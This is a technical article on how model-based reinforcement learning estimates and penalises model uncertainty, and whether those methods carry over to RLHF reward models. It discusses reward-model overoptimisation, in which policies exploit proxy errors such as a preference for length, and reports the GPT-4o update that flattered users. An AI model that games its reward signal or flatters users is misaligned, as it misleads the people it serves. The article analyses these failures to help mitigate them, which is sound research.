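# Uncertainty methods from model-based reinforcement learning applied to learned reward models

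## Two kinds of learned model and how optimisation exploits their errors

Reinforcement learning is machine learning from a numerical reward instead of from worked answers. Training adjusts the system's policy, which is its rule for choosing actions, so that it earns more reward. Two areas of the field use a second learned model, whose predictions stand in for feedback from the world. Model-based reinforcement learning, used mostly for robots and other control problems, trains a model to predict what an action will do. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard stage in training chatbots, trains a model to predict which answers people will prefer.

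In both areas, the policy then trains against a model that has errors, and with enough training it tends to exploit them. Control researchers have methods for this problem, many of which start from an estimate of the model's uncertainty. Whether those methods carry over directly to language models depends on how similar the two set-ups are.

### From states and actions to a plan

For a legged robot learning to run, the state is a list of joint angles and velocities, and the action is a set of motor torques. Engineers record the robot as it moves, and each time step yields a training example made up of the state, the action and the next state. The dynamics model is a function fitted to these examples. Lambert and Calandra (2023) define it in *The Alignment Ceiling* as a map from the current state and action to the next state. The labels are measurements, and collecting them requires only running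 the robot.

A planner then tries out sequences of actions inside the model. For each sequence, it feeds the first predicted state back in to get the second, repeats this for some number of steps and adds up the reward along the imagined path. It picks the sequence with the highest total. The reward is usually a formula the engineers wrote, such as forward speed minus energy used, so only the dynamics need learning. Some methods train a policy on the imagined paths instead of planning again at each step. Both approaches are attractive because simulated steps use far fewer resources than real ones, as *Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning via Model-Ensemble Exploration and Exploitation* (2021) notes. When the robot carries out the plan, the engineers see which state it actually reached.

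### From comparisons to a chatbot

In RLHF, the prompt serves as the state and the whole response as the action. Lambert and Calandra point out that no state follows the response, so there is no chain of predicted states. The reward function is unknown, however, because nobody can write a formula for qualities such as what makes a good letter of condolence.

To train a reward model, developers collect pairs of responses to the same prompt, ask an annotator which is better, and fit the model to the choices. The reward model is typically a language model with an extra output that gives a single number for a prompt and response. Each label carries one bit of information, and annotators never supply the score a response should have.

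To get from choices to scores, developers usually assume the Bradley-Terry model. If r(x, y) is the reward of response y to prompt x, the chance that an annotator prefers y₁ to y₂ is

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)])).

Equal rewards give an even chance, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of three points gives 95%. Training minimises the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the annotator's actual choice, which for one comparison comes to

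loss = log(1 + exp(−[r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected)])).

Because only the difference appears, comparisons fix rewards only up to a constant for each prompt.

The language model now trains to produce responses that score well. Left to itself it could drift anywhere, so the usual objective includes a charge for leaving the reference policy π₀, the model as it stood before this stage:

maximise the average of r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π₀).

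KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far the new distribution of responses has moved from the old one, and β sets the strength of the penalty. For a single response, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, subtract from the reward β times the natural logarithm of the ratio of the response's new probability to its old one. A response that training has made ten times more likely therefore loses about 2.3β. Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Where and What to Reward?*, write out the same objective but set β to zero in their experiments, which removes the penalty.

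Best-of-n sampling optimises against the reward model without further training. The developer draws n responses to a prompt, scores them all and keeps the highest-scoring one. This shifts the distribution of responses that users see away from the policy's own distribution. According to the standard formula, the KL divergence between the two is log n − (n − 1)/n, which is 1.4 nats for ten samples and 3.6 for a hundred.

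### Why a maximiser finds the errors

Suppose that ten responses to a prompt are equally good, and that the reward model scores each one with an independent error drawn from a standard normal distribution. The errors average zero, so the score of a response chosen before scoring is right on average. Best-of-n picks the response with the highest score, which here is the one with the most positive error. That score overstates the response's quality by about 1.54 on average. With 100 equally good candidates, the average overestimate rises to about 2.51, while the true reward stays the same.

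Responses do differ in quality, so some of the gain from searching for a high score is real. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, calculate how much for a simple case in which the score equals the true reward plus independent normal noise. The real share of the top response's lead over the average is the variance of the true reward divided by the sum of the two variances. If the true reward and the noise both have a standard deviation of one, the highest-scoring of 100 responses scores about 3.5 above average, and half of that lead is real.

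This arithmetic explains why the true reward rises more slowly than the score, but not why it would fall. Gao and colleagues measured true rewards that fell, and they attributed most of the fall to optimisation moving the policy towards responses unlike anything in the reward model's training data. Suppose longer answers were better in every comparison the annotators saw. The reward model learns that length is good, and a policy trained against it writes longer and longer answers, well past the point where length helps.

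The same goes for a planner. If a dynamics model wrongly predicts that a certain stumble adds speed, every plan containing the stumble looks good, and a thorough search will find one. *Model-Ensemble Trust-Region Policy Optimization* (2018) reports that plain model-based training tends to suffer from such model bias and from numerical instability, and fails to learn a good policy. *When to Trust Your Model* (2019) argues that relying on a learned model for most of training requires some account of how well it generalises beyond its data. Running the plan on the robot exposes the error because the robot falls over, whereas in RLHF the score keeps rising and nothing contradicts it unless someone collects more human judgements.

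Testing a reward model on held-out comparisons gives little protection against overoptimisation, because those comparisons contain few unfamiliar responses. Lambert's *Lecture 9*, from a course on RLHF, distinguishes overoptimisation from overfitting. An overfitted model does worse on held-out data, whereas an overoptimised policy keeps scoring higher, even on held-out prompts, without benefiting users. Lambert calls this a problem of measurement rather than generalisation. That seems half right, since a reward model that fails on unfamiliar responses has failed to generalise.

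This happens in real products too. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to its GPT-4o model that flattered users and validated their doubts and anger, and began withdrawing it three days later. The update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the company's early assessment that several changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. Offline tests and a trial with a small number of users had both looked good. Because several things changed at once, how much of the problem came from optimising a faulty reward cannot be determined from this episode and would have to be tested by experiment.

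### The gold and proxy test bed

Such an experiment needs the true reward, and asking people about every response is expensive. Gao and colleagues instead took a reward model with 6 billion parameters, called it the "gold" model, and treated its scores as the truth. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the higher-scoring response as the better one, and held back a tenth of the pairs for testing. They trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the rest. They then optimised language models of the GPT-3 series against a proxy alone, and used the gold model to check whether the responses were actually improving.

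The proxy score kept rising. The gold score rose, flattened and then fell. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, they found that two formulas fitted the gold score:

- best-of-n sampling: d(a − b·d)
- reinforcement learning: d(a − b·log d)

The coefficient a is roughly the early rate of gain, and b determines how much that rate falls later. Under the best-of-n formula, the gold score peaks at d = a/2b and returns to its starting value at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using runs with up to 1,000 samples per prompt, and it then predicted the results at 60,000. Larger proxies had a smaller b. Training on more comparisons also helped, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 barely beat chance. Reinforcement learning moved a much larger KL distance than best-of-n for the same improvement, so a given KL distance does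 not mean the same amount of optimisation under both methods.

These curves are dated, and their shape is more worth remembering than the numbers. The models are from 2022, and the labels contain no noise. The gold model belongs to the same family as the proxies, so they may well share errors that a human judge would not make. Gao and colleagues also say that the set-up leaves out any gap between what labellers choose and what people want.

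*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) repeats the same design with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, and up to 300,000 comparisons, to find how far a policy should move for a given amount of preference data. The achievable gain grows roughly as √min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL budget. This formula fits the measurements with R² between 97% and 99%. Once K passes about log M, further optimisation adds no gain and risks overoptimisation.

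Because of the logarithm, adding data raises the ceiling very slowly. Taken literally, the result implies that doubling the ceiling requires raising M to the fourth power, for example from a thousand comparisons to a trillion. The proof of the upper limit allows the policy to use the comparisons in any way, so no better treatment of uncertainty could beat it. However, the proof assumes that each response's reward is independent of every other's. Real reward models generalise from one response to similar ones, so the literal ceiling is probably too low.

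### Where learned reward models remain in use

Developers no longer need a learned reward for some tasks, because a program can check a sum or run a test suite. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, advises making tasks checkable whenever possible, because a policy can exploit the errors in a learned approximation. It also says that programs mostly cannot check open-ended helpfulness.

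Yin and colleagues trained some versions of a small base model with an automatic verifier and others with a reward model. On AlpacaEval 2, a test of open-ended conversation, the best version trained only with a verifier won 35% of its comparisons, and the version trained on chat prompts with a reward model won 61%. Large developers split training between verifiers and reward models in a similar way. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), NVIDIA's account of its October 2026 models, describes sending each training sample to either a verifier or a reward model, with a separate RLHF stage for chat.

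Reward models are changing, though. NVIDIA's earlier *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) describes a generative reward model, which writes out the strengths and weaknesses of two responses before scoring them, and cites evidence that such models generalise better than Bradley-Terry ones. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) drops the conventional single-number reward model and has the policy network itself judge hard-to-verify responses against written rubrics. Such a judge is still a learned model with errors, and if it shares a network with the policy, the two presumably share some blind spots.

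### Uncertainty, and four views of what to do about it

Control researchers divide a model's uncertainty into aleatoric and epistemic. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness in the data. A gust of wind may push a robot either way, and two careful annotators may disagree about which of two jokes is funnier. Coste and colleagues put typical agreement between annotators at 60 to 75%, and more labels of the same sort would measure the split more precisely without removing it. Epistemic uncertainty comes from missing data, as when the robot has never walked on ice or no annotator has compared answers in a certain style, and collecting more data would help. A policy does most harm where the data has run out, so a method that treats annotator disagreement as epistemic uncertainty will be cautious in the wrong places.

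Researchers draw four different conclusions for reward models. Coste and colleagues apply the method from control directly, training several reward models on the same comparisons and lowering the reward wherever the models disagree. Others stay pessimistic without estimating uncertainty, by changing the training objective so that the policy gains little from responses the comparisons do not cover. A third group uses disagreement to decide where to collect new labels, much as *Model-Ensemble Trust-Region Policy Optimization* suggested sending a policy to the states where its dynamics models differ. Sceptics argue that the analogy with control is misleading, and can cite Lambert and Calandra's observation that RLHF has no environment in the usual sense.

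## How model-based reinforcement learning measures what its model does not know

The control methods that researchers now propose for reward models start from an estimate of how wrong each prediction might be. An ordinary neural network does not provide this estimate. It takes a state and an action and returns one predicted next state, without indicating whether its training data contained many similar examples or none.

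Deisenroth and Rasmussen (2011), in *PILCO*, attributed much of the resulting trouble to choosing a single function. Many functions fit a small set of recorded transitions. They nearly agree at the recorded points but diverge elsewhere, so a planner that uses only one treats an arbitrary guess as fact once its plan leaves the data. Deisenroth and Rasmussen kept the whole range of plausible functions and used the spread between them as the measure of uncertainty. Control researchers still use a version of this method, now mostly with neural networks.

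### PILCO and Gaussian processes

PILCO's dynamics model is a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions. For any state and action, it gives a normal distribution for the change in state. The prediction depends on how similar the new input is to the recorded ones. Similarity is one for identical inputs and falls towards zero as the distance between them grows.

A single recorded transition is enough to show how the variance behaves. Suppose that the predicted change has a variance of 1 before any data arrive, and that measurement noise has a variance of 0.01. If k is the similarity between a new input and the recorded one, the new prediction has

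variance = 1 − k² / 1.01.

The formula makes uncertainty grow with distance from the data. At the recorded input, k is 1 and the variance is about 0.01. The model's length-scale sets how quickly similarity falls with distance. One length-scale away, k is 0.61 and the variance is 0.64. At three length-scales, the variance is back to almost exactly 1.

To evaluate a policy, PILCO predicts a distribution of states at every step. It starts with a normal distribution over the current state and passes that through the Gaussian process. The result is no longer exactly normal, so PILCO replaces it with a normal distribution of the same mean and variance, then repeats this for the next step. The policy's score is the total expected cost, which depends on the distance from a target state. If a policy leads to states unlike those in the recorded data, the predicted states spread widely and most of them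 miss the target.

Deisenroth and Rasmussen tested PILCO on a real cart with a pendulum hanging from it. It learned to swing the pendulum up and balance it from 17.5 seconds of experience, at most a tenth of what any published method they found had needed to learn the task from scratch. They also ran a simulated version in which the planner used the Gaussian process's mean prediction and ignored its variance, and this version failed to learn the task. The initial data contained no states near the upright position, so the planner relied on confident but essentially useless predictions there. Since only the treatment of uncertainty differed, this is good evidence that PILCO succeeded because it accounted for uncertainty.

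However, Gaussian processes are hard to use on bigger problems. The computation they require grows with the cube of the number of data points, and their usual similarity measure assumes smooth dynamics, which suits a swinging pendulum better than a foot striking the ground.

### PETS, step by step

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning in a Handful of Trials using Probabilistic Dynamics Models*, Chua, Calandra and colleagues (2018) tried to get similar uncertainty estimates from neural networks. Their method was PETS (probabilistic ensembles with trajectory sampling).

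Each network in the ensemble outputs a mean μ and a variance σ² for every number in the next state. Training minimises the negative logarithm of the probability that this normal distribution assigns to the state the robot actually reached. For one such number s′, leaving out constants, the loss is

(μ − s′)² / σ² + log σ².

A larger σ² shrinks the error term of the loss but increases the second term. For inputs with a typical squared error of 0.09, the loss is lowest when σ² is also 0.09. The network therefore learns how noisy each kind of situation is without any labels for the amount of noise.

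A single network of this kind does not measure the uncertainty that comes from missing data, so Chua and colleagues trained five. For each network, they sampled the recorded transitions at random with replacement to make a training set as large as the original. Each set contains about 63% of the distinct transitions, some more than once. The networks also start from different random weights. All five make similar predictions where data are plentiful, but where data are scarce, the predictions depend on which few transitions each network received and how it extrapolates from them.

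Planning then goes as follows:

1. The planner samples a batch of candidate action sequences.
2. For each sequence, it makes 20 copies of the current state, called particles, and assigns each particle to one of the five networks.
3. At every imagined step, the assigned network gives a mean and a variance, and the planner draws the particle's next state from that normal distribution.
4. The planner adds up the reward along each particle's path. The average over the 20 particles is the sequence's score.
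5. The planner samples new sequences close to the best-scoring ones and repeats the search a few times.
6. The robot carries out only the first action of the winning sequence, and planning starts again from the state it reaches.

After each trial, the new transitions join the data and the networks train again.

Chua and colleagues tested two ways of assigning particles to networks. In TS1, each particle switches to a randomly chosen network at every step. In TS∞, each particle keeps the same network throughout, reflecting the assumption that the true dynamics do not change during a run. TS∞ can also separate the two kinds of uncertainty over a whole trajectory, because particles that share a network differ only through noise.

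Averaging over networks gives some protection against exploitation. Suppose one of five networks wrongly predicts a reward of 10 for a stumble and the other four correctly predict 0, while all five predict 5 for a steady gait. A planner using only the faulty network would choose the stumble, but averaging all five lowers the stumble's predicted reward to 2, so the planner chooses the steady gait. PETS does not penalize disagreement between networks, and a large enough error in one network could still lead the planner to choose the wrong action. Later methods add an explicit uncertainty penalty.

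### What PETS saved

Chua and colleagues compared PETS with model-free methods, which learn from experience without a dynamics model, on four simulated tasks: a cart and pole, a robot arm reaching for a target, the same arm pushing an object, and the half-cheetah, a two-legged runner with a 17-number state. On the half-cheetah, PETS needed 8 times fewer samples than Soft Actor-Critic and 125 times fewer than Proximal Policy Optimization to reach comparable performance. On all four tasks, it matched the final performance of Proximal Policy Optimization in under 100 trials. The learning curves show the best reward so far in each run, which hides any later drops in performance, but this is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

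Any dynamics model lets a planner practise without the robot, so Chua and colleagues compared four kinds of model to see how much of the saving came from the uncertainty estimates. An ensemble of networks with variance outputs did best overall, followed by a single network with a variance output, then an ensemble without variance outputs, and last a single plain network. The choice of model mattered more than how the planner moved particles through it.

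The single network came second, which does not quite fit the usual account of ensembles. Learning a noise level helped more than having several networks, even though these simulators have little randomness and Chua and colleagues added noise to the actions only in a separate test. A plausible explanation is that the variance output also covers errors the network makes because it fits sudden contacts badly. If so, some of the uncertainty that researchers label as aleatoric comes from the model's poor fit.

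### Splitting the variance

An ensemble's prediction amounts to picking a member at random and drawing a next state from its normal distribution. Let member i have mean μᵢ and variance σᵢ², let there be M members, and let μ̄ be the average of their means. For draws from member i, the average of the squared outcome is σᵢ² + μᵢ². Averaging that over the members and subtracting μ̄² gives the variance of the whole mixture:

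total variance = (1/M) Σ σᵢ² + [(1/M) Σ μᵢ² − μ̄²].

This is the law of total variance. The first term, the average of the members' variances, measures aleatoric uncertainty. The bracketed term, the variance of the members' means, measures epistemic uncertainty.

For example, three ensemble members might each predict a walking robot's speed one step ahead, in metres per second. Engineers have recorded many of the robot's walks in gusty wind but none on ice.

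| | Gusty wind | Ice |
|---|---|---|
| Members' means | 1.9, 2.0, 2.1 | 1.4, 2.0, 2.6 |
| Members' variances | 0.24, 0.26, 0.29 | 0.02, 0.03, 0.04 |
| Average of the variances (aleatoric) | 0.263 | 0.030 |
| Variance of the means (epistemic) | 0.007 | 0.240 |
| Total variance | 0.270 | 0.270 |

Both situations have the same average prediction, 2.0, and the same total variance (a standard deviation of 0.52 metres per second), so a planner that used only the total variance would treat them alike. In the wind, 98% of the variance is aleatoric, and another thousand windy walks would barely change it. On ice, 89% is epistemic, and a few recorded walks should bring the three means closer together.

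Depeweg, Hernández-Lobato and colleagues (2017), in *Decomposition of Uncertainty in Bayesian Deep Learning for Efficient and Risk-sensitive Learning*, worked out this split for Bayesian neural networks, which have a probability distribution over their weights. Each draw of the weights plays the part of an ensemble member. They then let an engineer decide how much each kind of uncertainty should count, by training a policy to minimise

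expected cost + Σ √(λₑ² · epistemic variance + λₐ² · aleatoric variance),

where the sum runs over time steps and the variances are those of the predicted cost. If the speeds in the table were costs, setting λₑ to 1 and λₐ to 0 would add 0.49 for the ice and only 0.08 for the wind. Swapping the weights would add 0.17 for the ice and 0.51 for the wind.

Depeweg and colleagues tried several weights for the penalties on epistemic uncertainty and noise, using fixed batches of recorded data from two simulators. On an industrial plant simulator, a policy trained with both weights at zero did badly, and in an example run its real costs diverged from the predicted ones after about 20 steps. Penalising epistemic uncertainty alone gave the best balance between cost and prediction error, and penalising noise as well made the results worse. On a wind turbine simulator, the best policies avoided noise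 because turbulence strongly affects costs there. The right weights therefore depend on the task, and an engineer can set them separately only if the model separates the two variances.

They also proved a result that explains why it makes sense to penalise epistemic variance. If the true dynamics are a random draw from the model's own distribution over weights, the epistemic variance of the cost equals the expected squared difference between the real average cost and the predicted one. This is a strong assumption, which fails if the network cannot represent the true dynamics or if every plausible set of weights shares the same mistake.

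Researchers still use the split. *Analytic Planning under Uncertainty with Moment Closure* (2026) merges an ensemble into a single normal distribution with the total variance above, and *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the epistemic part to decide which regions imagined trajectories may enter. *One Risk to Rule Them All* (Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes, 2022) deliberately combines the two parts, training policies to avoid highly variable outcomes whatever their cause, on the grounds that a bad result is equally bad either way.

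### Why the measured next state matters

These methods depend on sensors that record where the robot ended up. If the model predicts 2.0 metres per second and the robot moves at 2.3, the error is 0.3 metres per second, in the same units as the predicted standard deviation. The loss function compares the two directly, which trains the variance output to match the size of the errors. If the robot takes the same action from nearly the same state many times, the spread of the results measures the noise, regardless of what the ensemble members predict.

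Engineers can also check the estimates afterwards. If the errors follow a normal distribution with the predicted variance, about 68% fall within one standard deviation and about 95% within two. An engineer who finds only 30% within one standard deviation knows that the model is overconfident, and roughly by how much.

A reward model has no measured reward to learn from or check against, because annotators only choose between responses. Researchers can still compute the variance between the scores of an ensemble of reward models, but they have no measured reward to show whether that variance is the right size.

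### What ensembles get wrong far from the data

Chua and colleagues noticed that the loss does not constrain a network's variance output away from the training data, where it sometimes fell to zero or grew extremely large. They kept it between the lowest and highest values seen in training. These bounds rule out extreme variances but do not make the variances within them informative, so the small variances in the ice column of the table deserve little trust.

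The members' means have a different weakness. Because the networks share an architecture and most of their data, they may extrapolate in the same wrong direction. *Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Lu, Ball and colleagues, 2021) found that uncertainty estimates can be low for inputs far from the training data. A low estimate is harmless if the model's prediction is correct, so the paper also compared the estimates with the actual errors. It studied the offline setting, where the policy trains on recorded data and cannot collect more.

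Lu and colleagues tested the uncertainty estimates on recordings from other policies in the same environment and on policies that exploited the model. To get the exploiting policies, they trained policies inside the model with no penalty and picked the five whose predicted returns most exceeded their real ones. They then replayed the imagined states and actions in the true simulator. On the half-cheetah, the rank correlation between the ensemble's standard deviation and the true error was 0.82 for the recordings and 0.61 for the exploiting policies. On the hopper, a one-legged robot, it was 0.79 in both tests. The estimates therefore stay useful under optimisation, but on the half-cheetah they were clearly worse for exploiting policies, which are the case they are meant for. The standard deviation combines aleatoric and epistemic variance, and it ranked errors slightly better than a measure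 of disagreement alone.

A correlation shows whether larger errors come with larger uncertainty estimates, but not whether the estimates are the right size. Singh (2026), in *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale*, tested both on a published dynamics model for a four-legged robot, a five-member ensemble. Over trajectories of 100 steps, the rank correlation between the members' disagreement and the error was 0.90. But only 16% of errors fell within one standard deviation after a single step, and 4.6% over 100 steps, against the expected 68%. To reach 68%, Singh had to multiply the standard deviation by 6.6 at one step and by 31 at 100 steps, so no single correction factor works for both.

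Several design choices in that model contributed. The five members share one large network and differ only in small output layers, so they have 89% of their parameters in common. When Singh trained separate networks instead, the ratio of error to spread at 100 steps improved by a factor of about 1.8 on held-out data. The published code also feeds every member the ensemble's average prediction at each step, which keeps their differences from building up. Letting each member continue from its own predictions, as in TS∞, raised the share of errors within one standard deviation from 4.6% to 33%.

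The variance outputs had a separate fault. The code draws a sample from each predicted normal distribution and uses its squared distance from the true state as the loss. The average loss is (μ − s′)² + σ², which is lowest when σ is zero, so training pushes the predicted noise towards zero. On artificial data with known noise, Singh found that this loss made the predicted noise 22 times too small, while the likelihood loss that PETS uses estimated it almost exactly. The fault could be detected only because the prediction errors could be measured.

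Singh tested one robot with one gait and trained no policy, so the harm that wrongly sized uncertainty estimates do to control remains unknown. Ranking plans by uncertainty may be enough to choose between two with similar predicted rewards, but a planner that weighs a gain in reward against a risk of error also needs to know how large the uncertainty is. Singh also tried a different multiplier for each trajectory length. Over 100 steps, this brought the share of errors within one standard deviation back to 68%, but only 84% fell within two standard deviations instead of 95%, so large errors remained more common than the model implied. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) points out that estimates that are accurate on average may fail in rare, dangerous cases. An optimiser that searches for errors is likely to find those cases.

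Disagreement can also fall while errors grow. In *Biased Dreams*, Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026) studied Dreamer, a family of methods that learn from camera images and predict in a compressed internal state. They trained models on four simulated tasks, generated 50-step imagined trajectories from familiar and unfamiliar states, and replayed the same actions in the simulator. From unfamiliar states, disagreement began high but soon dropped to the level for familiar ones, even though the predicted body positions kept drifting away from those in the simulator. The models also overestimated rewards.

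Their explanation is that the imagined trajectories drift back to regions with plenty of training data, whether or not the real robot would go there. Each step then looks well supported even though the whole trajectory is wrong. In models that predict joint angles and velocities directly, unfamiliar trajectories usually become unstable, and disagreement rises with the error. Berger and colleagues suspect that better uncertainty estimates alone will not solve the problem, because it comes from how the model learns its internal state. Reward models have no imagined trajectories, so they cannot fail this way.

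## How model-based reinforcement learning plans around model error

An uncertainty estimate helps only if it is used in training. Control researchers have shortened simulated trajectories, penalized the policy for steps where the model is uncertain, and ended trajectories where the model seems unreliable. These methods matter most in the offline setting, where researchers can't run further trials to find errors that the policy has exploited. RLHF resembles that setting when developers collect all their comparisons before training the policy.

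### Short rollouts from real states

Errors compound along an imagined trajectory, called a rollout, because each prediction starts from the previous one. *When to Trust Your Model* calculates the worst case. Its calculation uses the return, which is the sum of rewards after each reward t steps ahead is multiplied by γᵗ, where the discount factor γ is slightly below one. With γ at 0.99, the return effectively covers 1/(1 − γ) = 100 steps.

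Suppose that the policy is the same one that collected the data and that rewards lie between −r_max and r_max. Suppose also that at each step, the model's probability for any event differs from the real one by at most ε. The paper's bound then becomes

real return ≥ return in the model − 2γ · r_max · ε / (1 − γ)².

The horizon is squared because an error can occur at any step and affect every later reward. If r_max is 1 and ε is 0.01, the subtracted term is 198, but the return can only range from −100 to 100. The bound therefore guarantees almost nothing about a long rollout, even when the model is off by only one percentage point per step.

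The paper's remedy is model-based policy optimization (MBPO), which starts each rollout from a state the robot actually visited. The current policy runs inside the model for k steps, and a model-free algorithm trains on the results. Model errors can therefore compound over only k steps, even if the task lasts 1,000.

Short rollouts also have a drawback, because they start from states that an earlier policy reached. Let ε_π measure how far the current policy has moved from that earlier one, and let ε_m be the model's error under the current policy. The paper's bound implies that extending rollouts from k to k + 1 steps improves the guarantee as long as γᵏ · ε_π is greater than ε_m. Without a measurement of ε_m, the analysis has to assume that it exceeds 2ε_π, which makes the best k zero, so the model isn't used at all. The paper therefore measured how model error grew as policies moved away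 from the data. The error grew more slowly for models trained on more data, which justified a small positive k.

On the hopper, the best schedule raised the rollout length k from 1 to 15 during training, but keeping k at 1 throughout preserved much of the benefit. Rollouts of 200 steps did worse, and at 500 steps the model was too inaccurate for the policy to learn effectively. On a simulated four-legged robot, MBPO needed 300,000 real steps to match the performance that Soft Actor-Critic reached after 3 million. The policy did not seem to exploit the model, since predicted returns closely tracked real ones on the hopper and tended to be too low on other tasks.

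*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, still teaches this method and notes that training often uses 5 to 20 times as many imagined transitions as real ones. *Trust the Model Where It Trusts Itself* (2024) adapts the rollouts to an estimate of where the model is reliable. RLHF has no rollout to shorten, since a chatbot's response is a single step, but its KL penalty is closely related to ε_π.

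### A lower bound on the real return

MBPO keeps collecting data, which correct the model. *MOPO* (Yu, Thomas et al., 2020) adapts MBPO to the offline setting, where no new data can be collected, by subtracting an uncertainty penalty from the reward. The paper justifies the penalty by deriving how far a policy's return in the model can be from its real return.

W_j is the expected return when a policy runs in the model for the first j steps and in the real world after that. W₀ is the real return, and W_j approaches the model return as j grows. The model return minus the real return is therefore the sum of W_{j+1} − W_j over all j ≥ 0.

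Each difference comes from a single step. W_j and W_{j+1} share the same history up to some state s and action a. The real world then supplies the next state for W_j, and the model supplies it for W_{j+1}. After that, both continue in the real world. If V(s′) is the real expected return from state s′, what matters is

G(s, a) = average V(s′) under the model − average V(s′) under the real dynamics.

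Adding up the differences gives

return in the model − real return = γ · E[Σ γᵗ · G(s_t, a_t)],

where the average runs over the model's own rollouts. A computer can generate these without touching the robot, but G is unknown because it depends on the real dynamics.

Yu and colleagues replaced G with an upper limit. Let u(s, a) be at least as large as the difference that the model's error could make to the average of any function with values between −1 and 1. If V never exceeds c in size, then G never exceeds c · u in size. Setting λ = γc gives

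real return ≥ E[Σ γᵗ · (r(s_t, a_t) − λ · u(s_t, a_t))].

The right-hand side is an ordinary return inside the model, with λu subtracted from each reward, so any reinforcement learning algorithm can maximise it. The policy's real return will be at least as high as this value.

A second result limits how much this caution can reduce MOPO's return. A policy's penalty is the discounted sum of λu along its rollouts. The real return of MOPO's policy is at least any other policy's real return minus twice that other policy's penalty. For example, if an adventurous policy has a real return of 100 and a penalty of 40, MOPO is guaranteed a return of at least 20. If a policy close to the recorded behaviour has a real return of 60 and a penalty of 5, the guarantee rises to 50.

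These guarantees require u to be at least as large as the true error everywhere, and no one knows how to ensure that with a neural network. Yu and colleagues used the largest standard deviation that any ensemble member predicts, and acknowledged that this choice has no theoretical backing. The theoretical λ also makes the penalty very large. With rewards of at most 1 and γ at 0.99, λ is 99, so an error bound of 0.01 subtracts 0.99 from the reward. Yu and colleagues therefore tuned λ by experiment.

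The derivation also assumes that the reward function is known. When it isn't, Yu and colleagues treat the reward as an extra part of the next state, so u must also cover error in the reward. In RLHF, u would need to cover only the reward error.

### Stopping where the models disagree

*MOReL* (Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues, 2020) used a cut-off instead of a gradual penalty. It labels each state-action pair as known or unknown. An unknown pair sends the policy to an artificial state called HALT, which it can never leave and where it receives a large negative reward at every step. In the experiments, four dynamics models each predicted the next state, and the method labelled a pair unknown if any two predictions differed by more than a chosen threshold.

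The return in this altered model cannot exceed the real return by more than an allowance for the remaining errors in known regions and in the distribution of starting states. It can fall well below the real return, though, if the policy soon enters unknown territory. For a policy that first does so at step T, the extra shortfall is at most

2 · r_max · γᵀ / (1 − γ).

With r_max at 1 and γ at 0.99, this is 181 if T is 10 and 1.3 if T is 500. Kidambi and colleagues also proved that no offline method can do much better in the worst case.

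They ran the same training with and without the cut-off. Without it, the method at first did about as well as earlier offline methods, but on three of the four robots its real performance could fall quickly after a few hundred policy updates, much as the gold score falls in overoptimised language models. With the cut-off, performance rose almost steadily, and the return in the altered model never greatly exceeded the real return.

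Yu and colleagues prefer a gradual penalty because it lets a policy take a few risky steps and then return to familiar states. But a large enough error in predicted reward can outweigh the penalty. If the model wrongly predicts a reward of 50 beyond an uncertain step and the penalty is 10, a MOPO policy will take that step. MOReL ends the rollout before the policy can collect the false reward.

Benchmark scores do not show clearly whether MOReL or MOPO is better. On D4RL, a public collection of recorded robot data, a random policy scores 0 and an expert scores 100. Kidambi and colleagues reported an average of 64.4 for MOReL and 36.6 for MOPO over 12 datasets, but MOPO scored higher on all four half-cheetah datasets. Lu and colleagues point out that MOReL's scores come from a later version of D4RL with better recordings.

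The cut-off is still used. *Manifold-Constrained Energy-Based Transition Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) ends rollouts in unreliable regions and proves that this is equivalent to MOReL with a reward of zero after the stop. *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023) proves a performance guarantee for a version of MOReL that also learns its reward function, which brings the theory a little closer to RLHF.

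### Why pessimism suits fixed data

Both methods assume that underestimating a policy's value is better than overestimating it. *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?* (2020) explains why with the example of a gambler who must choose a slot machine using only past records.

Suppose machine A pays out 60% of the time and the records contain 400 plays of it. Ten other machines pay out 50% of the time, with only four recorded plays each. There is a 98% chance that at least one of these ten paid out three or more times. A player who picks the machine with the best recorded average will therefore almost always choose a worse machine than A.

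If the player subtracts 1/√n from each machine's average, where n is the number of recorded plays, Machine A drops from about 0.60 to 0.55. A machine with four plays loses 0.5, so even a perfect record leaves it at 0.5. The player then chooses A almost every time. Subtracting the same amount from every machine would not change the choice, so an uncertainty estimate is useful only if it separates well-supported options from poorly supported ones.

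The paper generalises the example by splitting a learned policy's shortfall from the best policy into three parts:

- the amount by which the estimates are too high along the learned policy's own path
- the amount by which they are too low along the best policy's path
- any failure to maximise the estimates.

The first part, which the paper calls spurious correlation, causes the overestimation, because the same data produced both the estimates and the policy chosen to maximize them. If the penalty is at least as large as the error, no estimate is too high and this part disappears. The second part remains, and is at most twice the penalty along the best policy's path. The data therefore need to cover only one good policy well, rather than every policy that training might try.

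No algorithm can remove the second part completely, because data that lacks good behaviour cannot show what return that behaviour would produce. In Kidambi and colleagues' experiments, MOReL reached a return of 6,028 on the half-cheetah with data from a partly trained policy, but 2,698 with the same amount of data from a random policy. *False Correlation Reduction for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) builds its penalty from an ensemble and reaches the same limit. Its proof assumes that the penalty exceeds the error with high probability.

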